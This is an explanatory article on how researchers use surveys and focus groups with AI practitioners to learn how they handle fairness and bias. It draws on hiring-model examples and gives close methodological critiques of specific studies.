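# Surveys and focus groups with AI practitioners on fairness: how researchers learn the ways developers handle bias

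## What is being studied, and with which methods

Researchers use surveys and focus groups with AI practitioners to learn how they think about fairness and handle bias. An AI practitioner is anyone who works, in any role, on a team that builds products or services using AI. In a survey, many practitioners separately answer the same fixed questions. In a focus group, a few of them discuss the subject with a moderator. Researchers took up this work around 2018, and it has grown quickly. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, counted 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners up to August 2025, on fairness and related subjects such as privacy and safety.

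### How bias gets into a hiring model

A model that scores job applicants illustrates most of what these studies ask about. The best-known case comes from Amazon, where a team began in 2014 to build programs that rated résumés from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article, drew on five people familiar with the work. The team had trained its models on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. The models gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed", raised the score. Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but other patterns in the text could still have the same effect. The tool also recommended unqualified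 people for all kinds of jobs. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Bias here means a systematic skew in data, models or human judgement that can make a system unfair, even if nobody intends it. Suresh and Guttag (2019) distinguish seven sources of bias in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, three of which are easy to see in hiring. Historical bias arises when the data are accurate but the world they describe is skewed, as with Amazon's ten years of mostly male applicants. Representation bias arises when the data hold too few examples of some group for the model to work well on that group. Measurement bias arises when the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one the employer cares about.

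Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary colleagues at a hospital to show why the source of bias matters. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more cases in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model to predict which applicants would make suitable lab technicians, using their résumés and the ratings people gave them. It passes over women, so he collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve. The ratings reflect the raters' bias, and collecting more from the same source repeats it. A practitioner's report that the team "collected more data" therefore means little unless we know where the bias came from.

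Workday, a maker of human-resources systems, must face claims in a California court that its AI software unlawfully screened out job applicants, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Employers can also now give résumés to a large language model, the kind of general text system behind chatbots, without training it on their own past decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen such models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for the name, and had the models decide who should get a phone call. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with distinctively Black names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no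 clear gap. The later models also mostly favoured women.

But the answer also depends on the model's task. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took 2,484 résumés, gave each a male and a female version for six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This doesn't clearly contradict Gao and colleagues, because the versions differed in more than the name. The men's might mention a "technical lead" where the women's had a "people manager", and that wording accounted for a good part of the gap. Still, a practitioner asked whether a system is biased first has to settle which groups and which output the question is about, and two people on one team could honestly give opposite answers.

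### What "fair" can mean

Broadly, fairness is the absence of undesirable differences in how a system treats or serves groups or individuals, but people disagree about which differences are undesirable.

Group fairness compares groups as wholes. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires that the model select the same share of each:

P(shortlisted | woman) = P(shortlisted | man)

If 100 men and 50 women apply for a job and the model shortlists 20 of the men, statistical parity requires it to shortlist 10 of the women. A second group criterion, equality of opportunity, requires it to shortlist the same share of qualified people from each group. If 40 of the men and 10 of the women are qualified, and the model shortlists only qualified people, a list of 20 men and 10 women includes half of the qualified men and all of the qualified women. It therefore meets the first criterion but fails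 the second. Shortlisting only 5 women would meet the second but fail the first. Engineering cannot remove this conflict as long as the shares of qualified applicants differ and the model shortlists only qualified people, and which criterion should give way is not a technical question. The standard for "qualified" also matters a great deal, since it may come from the same doubtful ratings that made the hospital's model fail.

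Individual fairness compares persons. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, stated it as the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly, and gave it a mathematical form:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two candidates, and d(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1 for how much they differ in what matters for the job. M(x) is the model's probabilities of each outcome for candidate x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With only two outcomes, shortlisted or not, the rule means that if two candidates differ by 0.05, their chances of being shortlisted may differ by at most five percentage points. A model can satisfy statistical parity and still break this rule. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) contains a small hiring table in which the model selects a third of the men and a third of the women, yet treats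 some similar candidates differently.

The weak point is d, the measure of how alike two candidates are, because somebody has to choose it. Dwork and colleagues counted the availability of such a measure among the most challenging parts of their proposal. They imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

The literature contains over twenty definitions of fairness, according to Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Engineering*. Some are causal, and require that a prediction not depend on gender through any chain of cause and effect. Another only forbids the explicit use of a sensitive attribute such as gender. Meeting that definition by removing a gender field would not have addressed the chess club on Amazon's résumés. The right definition can also depend on the use. In an earlier version of their framework, *A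 Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) observed that predictions independent of group membership might make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where a patient's sex can help to explain the symptoms.

All of these criteria deal with decisions, so they mostly address allocational harm, in which a system withholds a job, a loan or some other opportunity from members of a group. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays people. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), which credits the distinction to Barocas and colleagues, gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. One hiring tool can cause both kinds of harm. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, the models also wrote a short rationale for each candidate. They described the female versions with more words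 for warmth and fewer for drive and competence, though largely because of the descriptive wording that the researchers had put into the résumés. A team that checks only selection rates would miss such a difference.

### Whom researchers ask, and about what

The wide definition of a practitioner comes from Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, the first large study of commercial teams. They interviewed engineers, but also a chief executive, data collectors, product managers and user-experience designers. This breadth is useful because the person who decides which résumés to collect may affect the result as much as the person who trains the model. Ferrara and colleagues addressed their survey of 117 professionals to software engineers and data scientists, who are better described as "developers". Two studies of "practitioners"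 may therefore cover rather different groups of people.

Researchers ask practitioners about their attitudes, practices and needs. An attitude is what someone values or believes, for instance that a shortlist should contain men and women in proportion to the applicants. A practice is what a team does, such as comparing men's and women's selection rates before each release or waiting for complaints. A need is something the team lacks and would use if it had it, such as a lawful way to learn applicants' gender, without which it cannot compute those rates. Answers about one of these are poor evidence about the other two, because a data scientist may care a great deal about fairness, work on a team that never tests for it, and want a tool that nobody has built.

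Practitioners' needs are the hardest to study, because people tend to ask for what they already know exists. Holstein and colleagues therefore asked interviewees to imagine a magical oracle that would answer any question while their team was dealing with a fairness problem. The questions interviewees wanted to ask showed what they were missing.

### Why researchers began to ask

For most of the 2010s, computer scientists who worked on fairness wrote definitions like those above and designed algorithms to satisfy them. Such an algorithm might give more weight to some training examples, add a fairness constraint during training, or set a different pass mark for each group afterwards. Most of this work assumed that the dataset was fixed and that the developer knew each person's gender or race. Few people had checked whether either assumption held in a working team.

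*Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* (Barocas and Boyd, 2017) described how critics of data science had turned legitimate concerns into doubts about practitioners' ethical awareness, with carelessness and indifference as the main explanation. One way to test this claim about what practitioners think and do at work is to talk to them.

For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people in late 2016, mostly public servants and contractors who built models or managed projects for governments, in fields such as taxation, policing, justice and child protection. They objected that researchers were building fairness tools "in isolation" from the people and places that would use them. The participants worked in five member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. The researchers did not name the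 countries, but said the United States was not among them. One interviewer conducted all the interviews, seventeen in person and ten by telephone, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer took notes instead of recording, since public bodies often forbid recordings and people speak less freely on tape.

The interviews followed no rigid script. Interviewees described their role and their project, and the interviewer steered towards fairness and accountability when the chance arose. For example, the interviewer asked whether anything "surprising or unexpected" had happened, which drew out stories from people who had never thought of their work in terms of fairness. The researchers then labelled passages of the notes and grouped the labels, a procedure close to thematic analysis.

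Some of the stories show practitioners thinking carefully about their data. A modeller in a justice ministry had kept race out of a model of reoffending, even though race predicted well and a senior academic had asked why the ministry was not using it. The modeller was describing measurement bias without using the term, because the data recorded convictions rather than offences, and some groups may be more likely to be convicted. In a regional police department, a model meant to find human trafficking flagged only car washes, because nearly all the recorded cases came from a single search of car washes after a tip-off. A fairness metric that treats the records as accurate would not have detected either problem.

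Veale and colleagues concluded that practitioners mostly relied on people to notice fairness problems and to deal with them, through advice, informal rules and human review, without mathematical proof that the remedies worked. They warned researchers not to assume that those who buy and deploy these systems are naïve about fairness. They chose interviewees for variety rather than representativeness, so the interviews show that these problems and workarounds exist, but not how common they are.

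### Four ways of asking

Researchers have four main ways to ask practitioners how their teams find out that a product is biased, and each produces different data.

In a survey, everyone gets the same questions, usually with ready-made answers, so the researcher can report what share of respondents chose each one. An item might ask how accurate the statement "We discover serious fairness problems only after we have released the product" is for the respondent's team, with answers on an ordered scale from "Not at all" to "Extremely", known as a Likert scale. Holstein and colleagues gave their respondents a similar statement.

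An interview yields one person's account, at length and in their own words. Most interviews with practitioners are semi-structured: the interviewer follows a guide but is free to pursue whatever comes up. For example, Boufaied (2025) held 26 such interviews with people across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Holstein and colleagues asked interviewees to recall times when their team had found fairness problems in its products, and then to describe what the team did next. Interviews, unlike survey items, let the researcher follow up on such accounts by asking who noticed the problem or why nobody had noticed it sooner.

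In a focus group, unlike in a series of individual interviews, the exchange among participants is part of the data. A moderator might ask, "One of you said that a customer spotted the problem first. Would it have come to light the same way where the rest of you work?" The others may agree, correct the speaker, offer a different account or fall into an awkward silence. The researcher analyses how participants respond to one another as well as what each of them reports.

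A workshop is a group session built around a task, and the participants usually make something, such as a diagram, a wall of sticky notes or a filled-in checklist. Researchers studying how practitioners discover bias might tell them, "Draw the steps from collecting the résumés to releasing the model, and mark each point at which somebody could have noticed that it was turning women away." Workshops and focus groups overlap, since people talk while they draw and a moderator may give a focus group something to react to. A study's label is therefore a less reliable guide to its method than whether the participants mainly talked or mainly made something, and which of the two the researchers analysed.

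## How surveys turn developers' answers into figures

Most studies in this field don't use surveys. Of the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used a survey. The surveys had 201 respondents on average, but several had about a thousand, so a typical survey probably had far fewer than 201. Three research teams, whose surveys had 117, 155 and 267 respondents, described in detail how they turned individual answers into published percentages, a process that can greatly affect the figures.

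### Where the questions and answers come from

Holstein and colleagues interviewed practitioners before writing their questionnaire. They began with half-hour conversations with six product managers to learn what was worth asking, then interviewed 29 more practitioners for 40 to 60 minutes each. The 35 interviewees came from 25 teams at ten major companies and worked on products such as image captioning, web search, chatbots and tutoring software. The researchers picked out individual remarks from about 25 hours of recordings and grouped similar ones repeatedly until they had a set of themes. These themes became the survey's answer choices, and respondents could also write in their own answers.

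The interviews gave the researchers answers they might not have thought of themselves. Collecting more data is an obvious remedy for a biased model, though interviewees disagreed about when to use it. A product manager on one image-captioning team called it the default starting place, while a developer on another called it a last resort because of the cost. Other remedies were less obvious. One captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". Several interviewees described "fail-soft" designs, which limit the damage when the system gets something wrong. The researchers could then ask a larger group which of these remedies they had tried.

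The drawback is that the questionnaire had no separate box for answers that none of the 35 interviewees gave, and respondents tend to tick a listed option rather than type a new one. The interviewees also weren't a cross-section of the industry. The researchers had looked for them partly on teams whose products had received press coverage for bias, and warned that they might be unusually motivated.

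Researchers can also run a survey first and then hold interviews. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a study of how companies involve outside people in building AI, the team interviewed survey respondents who had left an email address, to find out what explained the patterns in the answers.

Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-aware practices from developers' perspective*, asked practitioners to rate 28 "fairness-aware practices", such as balancing a dataset between groups or generating tests that look for discrimination. They had extracted these practices from 135 research articles in earlier work. A list drawn from research suits their question of how far academic methods reach working teams, but a team that deals with bias in a way no academic has written about could mention it only in an optional text box at the end.

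Ferrara and colleagues mixed closed questions, whose answers are easy to count, with open ones, which let respondents explain themselves. Open questions take more effort to answer, and researchers must read and label each response. Many respondents leave them blank. In this survey, 73 of the 117 respondents gave examples of how fairness had come up in their work.

Both teams first tried their questions out on a few people. Five doctoral students tested Ferrara's questions and found the ones about trade-offs too complicated, so the researchers rewrote them. Three machine-learning engineers tested Voria's and said that nobody could reasonably rate all 28 practices in one sitting. The researchers therefore split the list into three questionnaires of ten, nine and nine practices, each taking about 15 minutes. This affects the results because a mostly different group of people rated the practices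 in each questionnaire.

### Whose answers count

Anyone can open an online survey, so researchers need to screen out people who know nothing about the subject. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, the researchers could not filter directly for AI practitioners when recruiting, so they filtered for related skills such as coding, stated the requirement in the description, and began with questions about AI experience that ended the survey for anyone who didn't qualify.

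Ferrara and colleagues did most of their screening afterwards. They collected answers between 15 May and 5 June 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and received 197 submissions. Twenty came from people who said they had no professional experience of developing machine-learning systems. Another 32 had never worked on a project where fairness was critical, and six gave too little background to judge. Twelve more failed attention checks, which are questions planted to catch people who aren't reading, or gave nonsense answers. Finally, the researchers read the open answers and threw out ten submissions that seemed to come from a chatbot. (They give the middle three groups as 49 people. The groups add up to 50, which is also the number that leaves 117.)

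Voria and colleagues, who also used Prolific, sent people without machine-learning experience straight to the closing page. They discarded 91 of their 246 responses, including 71 from people who reported no such experience. In both surveys, more than a quarter of the people who came in said they lacked the relevant experience, although the researchers had set filters and asked such people to stay away. A screening question doesn't exclude people who guess which answer leads to payment and give it.

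Screening also determines which developers a survey's figures describe. Ferrara's 117 respondents all said that they had worked on projects with fairness requirements. That is reasonable for a study of people with experience, but it means the survey cannot estimate how many developers have such experience. At least 60% of the respondents had used each of five well-known fairness tools, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360. This figure cannot be applied to developers in general, because the researchers had removed 32 people who had no involvement with fairness. Voria and colleagues admitted anyone with machine-learning experience, reasoning that hardly anyone yet works as a fairness specialist, and let respondents answer "I have no idea" about any practice.

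Surveys differ in how they treat people who quit partway. In Ferrara and colleagues' survey, leaving early cancelled the submission. Of the 287 people who started Holstein and colleagues' survey, the researchers counted the 267 who had finished at least one section beyond the background questions. This keeps the views of someone who answered the questions on data collection but had to leave before the end. It also means that fewer than 267 people may have answered a given question.

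### Whether to tell respondents what fairness means

In their interviews, Holstein and colleagues left "fairness" undefined because they wanted to hear what practitioners took it to mean. They offered a definition only when an interviewee asked, and it was a broad one that covered systems performing differently for different groups in undesirable ways.

Ferrara and colleagues did not define fairness at the start of their survey because they thought a definition would steer the answers. Their opening page did include an example of discrimination, so respondents still had some prompting. Later the survey explained three families of formal definitions, based on statistics about groups, similarity between individuals, and cause and effect, and asked how clear, useful and feasible each was. The researchers deliberately kept these explanations general because they thought a concrete case from lending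 might lead people in other fields to answer about lending.

Voria and colleagues, from the same laboratory at the University of Salerno, instead explained fairness on the first page and introduced COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and that critics have accused of bias against Black defendants. They gave an example of how each of the 28 practices might apply to COMPAS. They argued that the survey would have been too abstract without examples.

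If nobody defines fairness, 117 people may be judging several different things under one name. With a shared example such as COMPAS, they are judging the same thing, but perhaps not the thing they deal with at work. COMPAS sorts people into risk classes from a table of data, so somebody who works on speech recognition has to figure out how the example applies to their own systems.

Respondents can misunderstand a concept even after a careful explanation. When Ferrara and colleagues asked for examples of similarity-based fairness, one respondent described making sure that the distribution of admitted students "is the same for all races". This is statistical parity, a group criterion, but the researchers reported it as an example of the similarity approach. This confusion makes the ratings of that approach harder to interpret, though we can't tell how many other respondents shared it.

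How the ratings compare also depends on where researchers divide the scale. Of the 117 respondents, 65 found the statistical definitions "very" or "extremely" clear, against 50 for the similarity definitions and 51 for the causal ones. By that count, the similarity and causal definitions are about equally clear. Yet Ferrara and colleagues concluded that practitioners find the causal definitions harder to understand, and the low ratings support this, since 33 people found the causal definitions slightly clear at best, against 25 for the similarity ones. The two counts differ because more people rated the similarity definitions "moderately" clear. Readers of a survey seldom see the whole distribution, only the share of answers above a cutoff the researchers chose.

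### Percentages of whom

Holstein and colleagues arranged their questionnaire in the order of a project, with a section for each stage from collecting the data to fixing problems in the finished product. The questionnaire used branching, so respondents' earlier answers determined which later questions they saw. Respondents whose teams had never detected a fairness issue, for example, were not asked how their teams fixed one. Branching spares people irrelevant questions, but many of the resulting percentages are based only on the respondents who saw that particular question.

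In the interviews, most people said that their teams saw the training data, rather than the model, as the most important place to intervene. In the survey, 65% of respondents said that their teams had some control over collecting and curating data, and 58% of those said that they currently considered fairness when doing so. But few interviewees had an orderly process, and one software engineer described data collection as "almost like the wild west". An engineer on an essay-scoring product said that the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students, but these were rare in the data and the team didn't know how to find them without scoring all the essays.

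Interviewees often said their teams learned of serious problems from customers or the press. As one engineer put it, you release the model and find out "if someone raises hell online". Interviewees said they handled security quite differently, looking for weaknesses in advance. In the survey, 51% rated it "very" or "extremely" accurate that their teams discovered serious issues only after deployment.

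When asked how much their team prioritised fairness, 21% of respondents answered "a lot" or "a great deal", 36% answered "not at all", and the other 43% chose an answer in between.

Another 21% said that their teams had tried to fix a fairness issue in a product. The two groups of 21% are the answers to different questions, and nothing suggests that they are the same people. Within the group that had tried a fix, the most common strategy was to collect more training data, which 73% had done. This figure is the easiest one to misquote. A writer in a hurry might report that "73% of practitioners deal with bias by collecting more data", which would be about 195 of the 267 respondents. The real number is:

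267 × 0.21 × 0.73 ≈ 41 people

That is 15% of the sample. The same calculation changes several of the other results. The number of people and the last column below are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

| What respondents said | Percentage in print | Who answered | People | Share of all 267 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team considers fairness when collecting data | 58% | The 65% with some control over data | 101 | 38% |
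| Team has found potential fairness issues | 49% | The 63% who got the question | 82 | 31% |
| Team collected more data to fix an issue | 73% | The 21% who had tried a fix | 41 | 15% |
| Team has fairness metrics ("very" accurate or more) | 23% | The 26% who got the question | 16 | 6% |
| Team works to reduce bias in labelling, at least sometimes | 69% | The 32% who got the question | 59 | 22% |
| Tools to reduce bias in labelling would be very useful or better | 69% | The 79% who got the question | 146 | 55% |

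The last two rows have the same printed percentage, but well over twice as many people wanted such tools as said their teams already did the work.

The right denominator depends on the claim. 73% is the right figure for describing what teams do once they decide to fix a problem. Dividing by 267 gives 15%, which is misleading here because the other 85% includes everyone who never tried.

When only some respondents get a question, the share for the whole sample can be uncertain. About 168 people were asked whether their team had found potential fairness issues, and about 82 of them said yes. The other 99 weren't asked, so the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 31%, if none of their teams had found an issue, to 68%, if all of them had. Teams that found no issues may still have had some. Of the people whose teams had found nothing, 80% suspected that there might be undetected issues,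 and 55% thought that these "probably" or "definitely" existed.

A few of the published percentages have no stated base, so readers have to infer it. Holstein and colleagues report that 40% of respondents had tried fail-soft designs to address fairness issues. Forty per cent of all 267 respondents would be 107 people, but only the 82 or so whose teams had detected issues were asked about addressing them, so the base must be smaller. From the context, I think the base is most likely the 21% of respondents who had tried a fix, which would make the figure about 22 people.

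The figure of 51% who found serious issues only after deployment is also hard to interpret. If it covers the whole sample, it represents 136 people, again more than the 82 whose teams had found any fairness issue. Either fewer people saw the statement, or some of them counted problems other than fairness as "serious issues". These answers therefore don't show that half of AI teams discover bias only after release.

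Holstein and colleagues also asked about 14 kinds of support, such as tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data or for predicting the side effects of a fix. Between 52% and 71% of those who answered said each would be "very" or "extremely" useful. Respondents could call a tool useful without committing to use it, so these answers are weak evidence about which one a team would spend a month learning. Given the 36% whose teams gave fairness no priority at all, the ratings seem to show goodwill towards the tools more than demand for them.

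These answers predate the paper's publication in May 2019. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues in which a larger share of respondents saw fairness as an important concern than in Holstein's, though the samples and designs differed. Deng and colleagues also found that studies published after 2023 more often describe teams with established procedures for fairness testing. The 2019 percentages are therefore a poor guide to present practice, though the point about denominators still holds.

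### Rating fairness and ranking it

The form of a question can matter as much as its wording. Ferrara and colleagues asked the same 117 people in two ways how important fairness is, and got answers that support rather different conclusions.

First they asked how relevant dealing with fairness was at each of four stages of a machine-learning project. For every stage, a clear majority answered "very" or "extremely", including 89 of the 117 respondents for data analysis and experimentation. Taken alone, these answers suggest that practitioners take fairness very seriously.

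They also had respondents compare fairness with six other qualities of a system: usability, reliability, speed, accuracy, security and safety, and ease of maintenance. For each one, respondents chose among five answers, from much less relevant than fairness to much more relevant. In most fields, respondents rated fairness below most of the other qualities, so the researchers call it a "second-class" aspect of quality. But in law, respondents put fairness above accuracy, and in transport they put it level with usability and speed.

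The two results are compatible, because a developer can think fairness relevant at every stage and still choose accuracy when the two conflict. Asking developers to compare priorities is more informative, since developers with a deadline have to choose, but the result depends on which other priorities are listed. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that had practitioners rank ethical principles against one another. Privacy ranked first in all four, while fairness was among the higher priorities in two and lower in the other two. One of these surveys, which Jakesch and colleagues published in 2022, also found practitioners more likely to put fairness above performance, whereas Ferrara's respondents mostly did the reverse. The samples differed, and the meaning of "performance" may have differed too, since Ferrara and colleagues used it for speed but many people in machine learning use it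 for accuracy.

The order of the questions could also have affected the comparison, because earlier questions can influence later answers. Before Ferrara's respondents compared fairness with accuracy, they had read about a case of discrimination and answered a series of questions about definitions of fairness. If this had any effect, it probably made fairness seem more important. The screening, which kept only people with experience of fairness projects, probably biased the answers in the same direction. Fairness still ranked low, which makes the overall result more believable.

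Researchers can spread out such effects by shuffling the questions for each respondent. That is hard when the questionnaire follows the stages of a project, and branching makes it harder, since some questions make sense only after others.

The results for particular fields are much less reliable. Respondents answered only for the group of fields they knew best. Of these, 65 answered for technical fields such as computer vision, 21 for social and cultural fields, 17 for economics, law and politics, and 14 for medicine and science. The researchers summarised each comparison by its most common answer. With 14 people and five possible answers, an answer can be the most common with only four responses. The finding that fairness matters much less than most other qualities in medicine comes from a group of this size, and Ferrara and colleagues call for larger studies of single fields.

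Many of the open answers also reveal little about the respondents' work. They describe what a method can do in general, for instance that a chi-squared test can reveal differences between groups, but not what the respondent did. The researchers had already removed the answers they believed a chatbot had written, so the remaining ones may well be genuine.

### From ratings to clusters

Voria and colleagues asked respondents to rate each practice from "very low" to "very high" on its positive impact on fairness, how often teams apply it, and how much effort it takes. Their three questionnaires received 155 valid responses (47, 52 and 56), so about 50 people rated each practice. There may have been fewer than 155 respondents, since one person could fill in more than one questionnaire.

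The researchers had 84 sets of answers to compare, because each of the 28 practices was rated for impact, frequency and effort. They used a statistical procedure to group the practices separately on each rating. For impact, the procedure starts by counting how many people chose each point on the scale for each practice. It reduces these counts to a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between practices. It then joins the most similar practices into pairs, and keeps joining the most similar groups until all 28 practices form a single tree. Cutting the tree at a suitable height leaves a few separate clusters, and a last step moves any practice that would fit better in another cluster. The researchers got three clusters for each rating and then named them.

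The most frequently applied cluster contained only four practices, all in data preparation: balancing the data, searching it for signs of discrimination, transforming it to meet fairness constraints, and multitask learning, a training technique meant to represent disadvantaged groups better. Several testing methods scored well for impact and took less effort, but respondents said that teams applied them less often. Holding interviews and surveys to establish what fairness should require of a system was among the most laborious practices. Voria and colleagues suggest that practitioners favour practices that are easy and already routine over those that would help most.

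That explanation is plausible, but the data don't fit it neatly. Multitask learning is one of the four most frequent practices and also one of the three that respondents considered most laborious. The names of the clusters can also mislead. The researchers describe the "High" impact cluster as showing participants' "unanimous opinion". For each of the two practices they use to illustrate it, "high" was the most common answer, but only 17 of the roughly 50 people who rated the practice chose it.

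The wording of the scale made it almost certain that all 28 practices would appear to have a positive impact. Respondents rated each practice's *positive* impact, with "very low" as the worst possible answer, so nobody could say that a practice does harm. Yet some fairness measures do cause harm. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees described changes that improved the metrics but made the product worse for users, and censoring certain outputs sometimes created new unfairness.

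"Frequency" has a different problem. Voria and colleagues wanted to know how often practitioners apply a practice or are willing to apply it, which are separate matters. "Average" frequency also means different things to different people. One respondent may be thinking of every release and another of every second project, and someone who wants to seem conscientious may overstate the frequency.

Respondents chose "I have no idea" for only 4% to 5% of the ratings, which the researchers took as a sign of expertise. It might equally mean that a practice sounds familiar enough to rate when it comes with a clear description and a worked example. Some of the practices are quite specialised, such as mutation testing, in which a developer makes small deliberate changes to see whether the tests catch them. It would be surprising if nearly everyone had used these practices to look for bias. The researchers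 accept that the answers may mix direct experience with theory and with guesses from other machine-learning work.

Still, the result about data preparation has some support, because it fits what Holstein and colleagues heard years earlier from a different group of people, and the two teams drew up their lists of answers in different ways. But it is unclear whether respondents were reporting work on fairness. Developers often balance and transform data to make a model more accurate. A developer who does this on every project and never looks at men and women separately could honestly tick "very high" for data balancing.

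## How focus groups with developers work

When a developer in a focus group says they often balance data, the moderator can ask whether the aim was fairness or accuracy, while a survey researcher can't follow up this way. The other developers can ask too, and they often have a better idea of what to ask.

*Focus Groups as Qualitative Research* (Morgan, 1997) treats interaction among participants as the defining feature of the method. A moderator who asks six developers the same question in turn, without any discussion among them, is therefore conducting six short interviews rather than a focus group.

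Suppose a moderator asks the team behind a résumé-screening model how it checks for bias. A data scientist answers that the team compares selection rates for men and women before each release. "Not the last two," says a product manager. The data scientist agrees, and explains that the check takes a day and both releases were late. A one-to-one interview with the data scientist would probably have produced only the first answer. Kitzinger (1995), in *Qualitative Research*, an introduction to focus groups for health researchers, lists this kind of correction among the advantages of bringing colleagues together. She gives the example of a health worker who says one thing until a colleague asks, "how about that time you didn't use a glove".

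People in a focus group remind one another of things and sometimes change their minds. In their handbook *Focus Groups* (2014), Krueger and Casey warn that other people's stories can alter how someone remembers an event, so a moderator should listen for changes in a person's account.

In a focus group, shared norms show up in what people joke about, what nobody disputes and what some participants try to hush up. Kitzinger once ran a group with old people in residential care in which some residents kept interrupting those who criticised the staff, saying "you can't complain". The discussion was poor evidence about the quality of the care but rather good evidence that residents feared punishment for being cheeky. Groups can also make people more outspoken. Kitzinger cites a study in which partners of people with AIDS made more angry comments about doctors in groups than in individual interviews.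 So we can't assume that developers will be either more or less guarded in a group than alone.

### From the invitation to the themes

A researcher first decides who should take part. Krueger and Casey, in *Designing and Conducting Focus Group Interviews*, advise six to eight people who have relevant experience and no power over one another. Kitzinger's ideal is four to eight. *Focus groups*, a textbook chapter, suggests three to five if people feel strongly about the topic and will talk without much prompting. Small differences in size matter because six people make fifteen pairs who could respond to each other, while three people make only three. Krueger (2015), in *Overview of Focus Groups*, notes that groups of four or five give each person more time to speak but yield fewer ideas in total.

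A single talkative member can skew a group's discussion, so researchers hold several groups. Krueger and Casey recommend three or four for each type of participant. Comparing data scientists with product managers would therefore take six to eight groups, or roughly 36 to 64 people. Neither of the focus-group studies of AI developers discussed below is close to that size.

The moderator works from a guide with about a dozen questions for a two-hour session. Beginners often write 20 or 30 and get shallow answers to all of them. The questions run from general to specific, and Krueger and Casey recommend spending at least half the time on the few that matter most. They avoid "why" questions, which put people on the defensive, and ask about a particular occasion instead. Rather than asking a development team "Why didn't you test for bias?", a moderator could say "Think back to your last release.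 What happened between the final version of the model and the launch?" The answer may reveal that nobody tested the model at all.

Early in the session, the moderator says little and lets participants talk to each other. Later, the moderator can press them on contradictions and ask those who disagree to explain why, so the researcher doesn't have to guess their reasons afterwards. Krueger and Casey tell moderators to wait through a five-second silence and avoid nodding, because participants quickly notice which remarks win approval and make more of them. This approval-seeking is a real risk when participants know that the moderator studies fairness professionally.

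Krueger and Casey recommend recording the audio and having an assistant take notes, because a moderator can't lead a discussion and write it down at once. Analysing a full transcript takes about two days per group. Working from notes and selected parts of the recording takes one to three hours, with a greater risk of error. Notes also tend to lose the order in which people made their points and who was answering whom.

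Coding starts as it does for interviews, but Kitzinger adds labels for how participants interact, such as deferring, censoring or changing their minds. In the résumé example, a researcher might label the data scientist's first answer "routine check" and the product manager's reply "correction by colleague". With only the first label, the researcher would have concluded that the team tests every release. If other groups tell similar stories, "teams skip checks to meet deadlines" could become a theme.

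Kitzinger advises against reporting focus group results as percentages, since participants who stay silent may be agreeing, bored or cautious. She also thinks a report should usually show some of the talk between participants, not just isolated quotations.

### Nine developers and a shared whiteboard

The clearest example of a focus-group study on fairness with company developers is *Assessing Perceived Fairness from Machine Learning Developer's Perspective* (Mishra and Khazanchi, 2023). It was a small study with three online groups, each made up of staff from one large American company. The first company worked in life insurance, finance and Medicare, the second was a railroad, and the third worked in transportation and logistics. The groups probably met in 2021 or 2022, judging by the grant that supported the work.

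Three people attended each session. The nine participants were data scientists and software developers, six men and three women. Mishra and Khazanchi report that 75% were extremely familiar with machine learning and 25% were experts. Those percentages are impossible with nine people, so perhaps only eight answered the voluntary background questionnaire.

Each session lasted 75 minutes on Zoom, with a shared online whiteboard called Miro. After an introduction and the questionnaire, the participants worked through three questions:

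1. How would you describe the fairness of machine-learning applications from your perspective?
2. What influences your belief about their fairness?
3. What practices or tools do you use to reduce bias?

For each question, the instructions told participants to write five to ten separate ideas on the whiteboard and comment on other people's. At the end the moderator summarised the ideas and asked the group to agree to close.

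The suggested rate was 15 to 30 ideas per person, which would have produced between 135 and 270 ideas from the nine people. The session can't have lasted much more than an hour, so each person would have needed a new idea every two to four minutes, even before anybody commented on anything. That is a reasonable way to collect a list, but it leaves little time to argue. The data were the notes themselves, a mixture of phrases and sentences.

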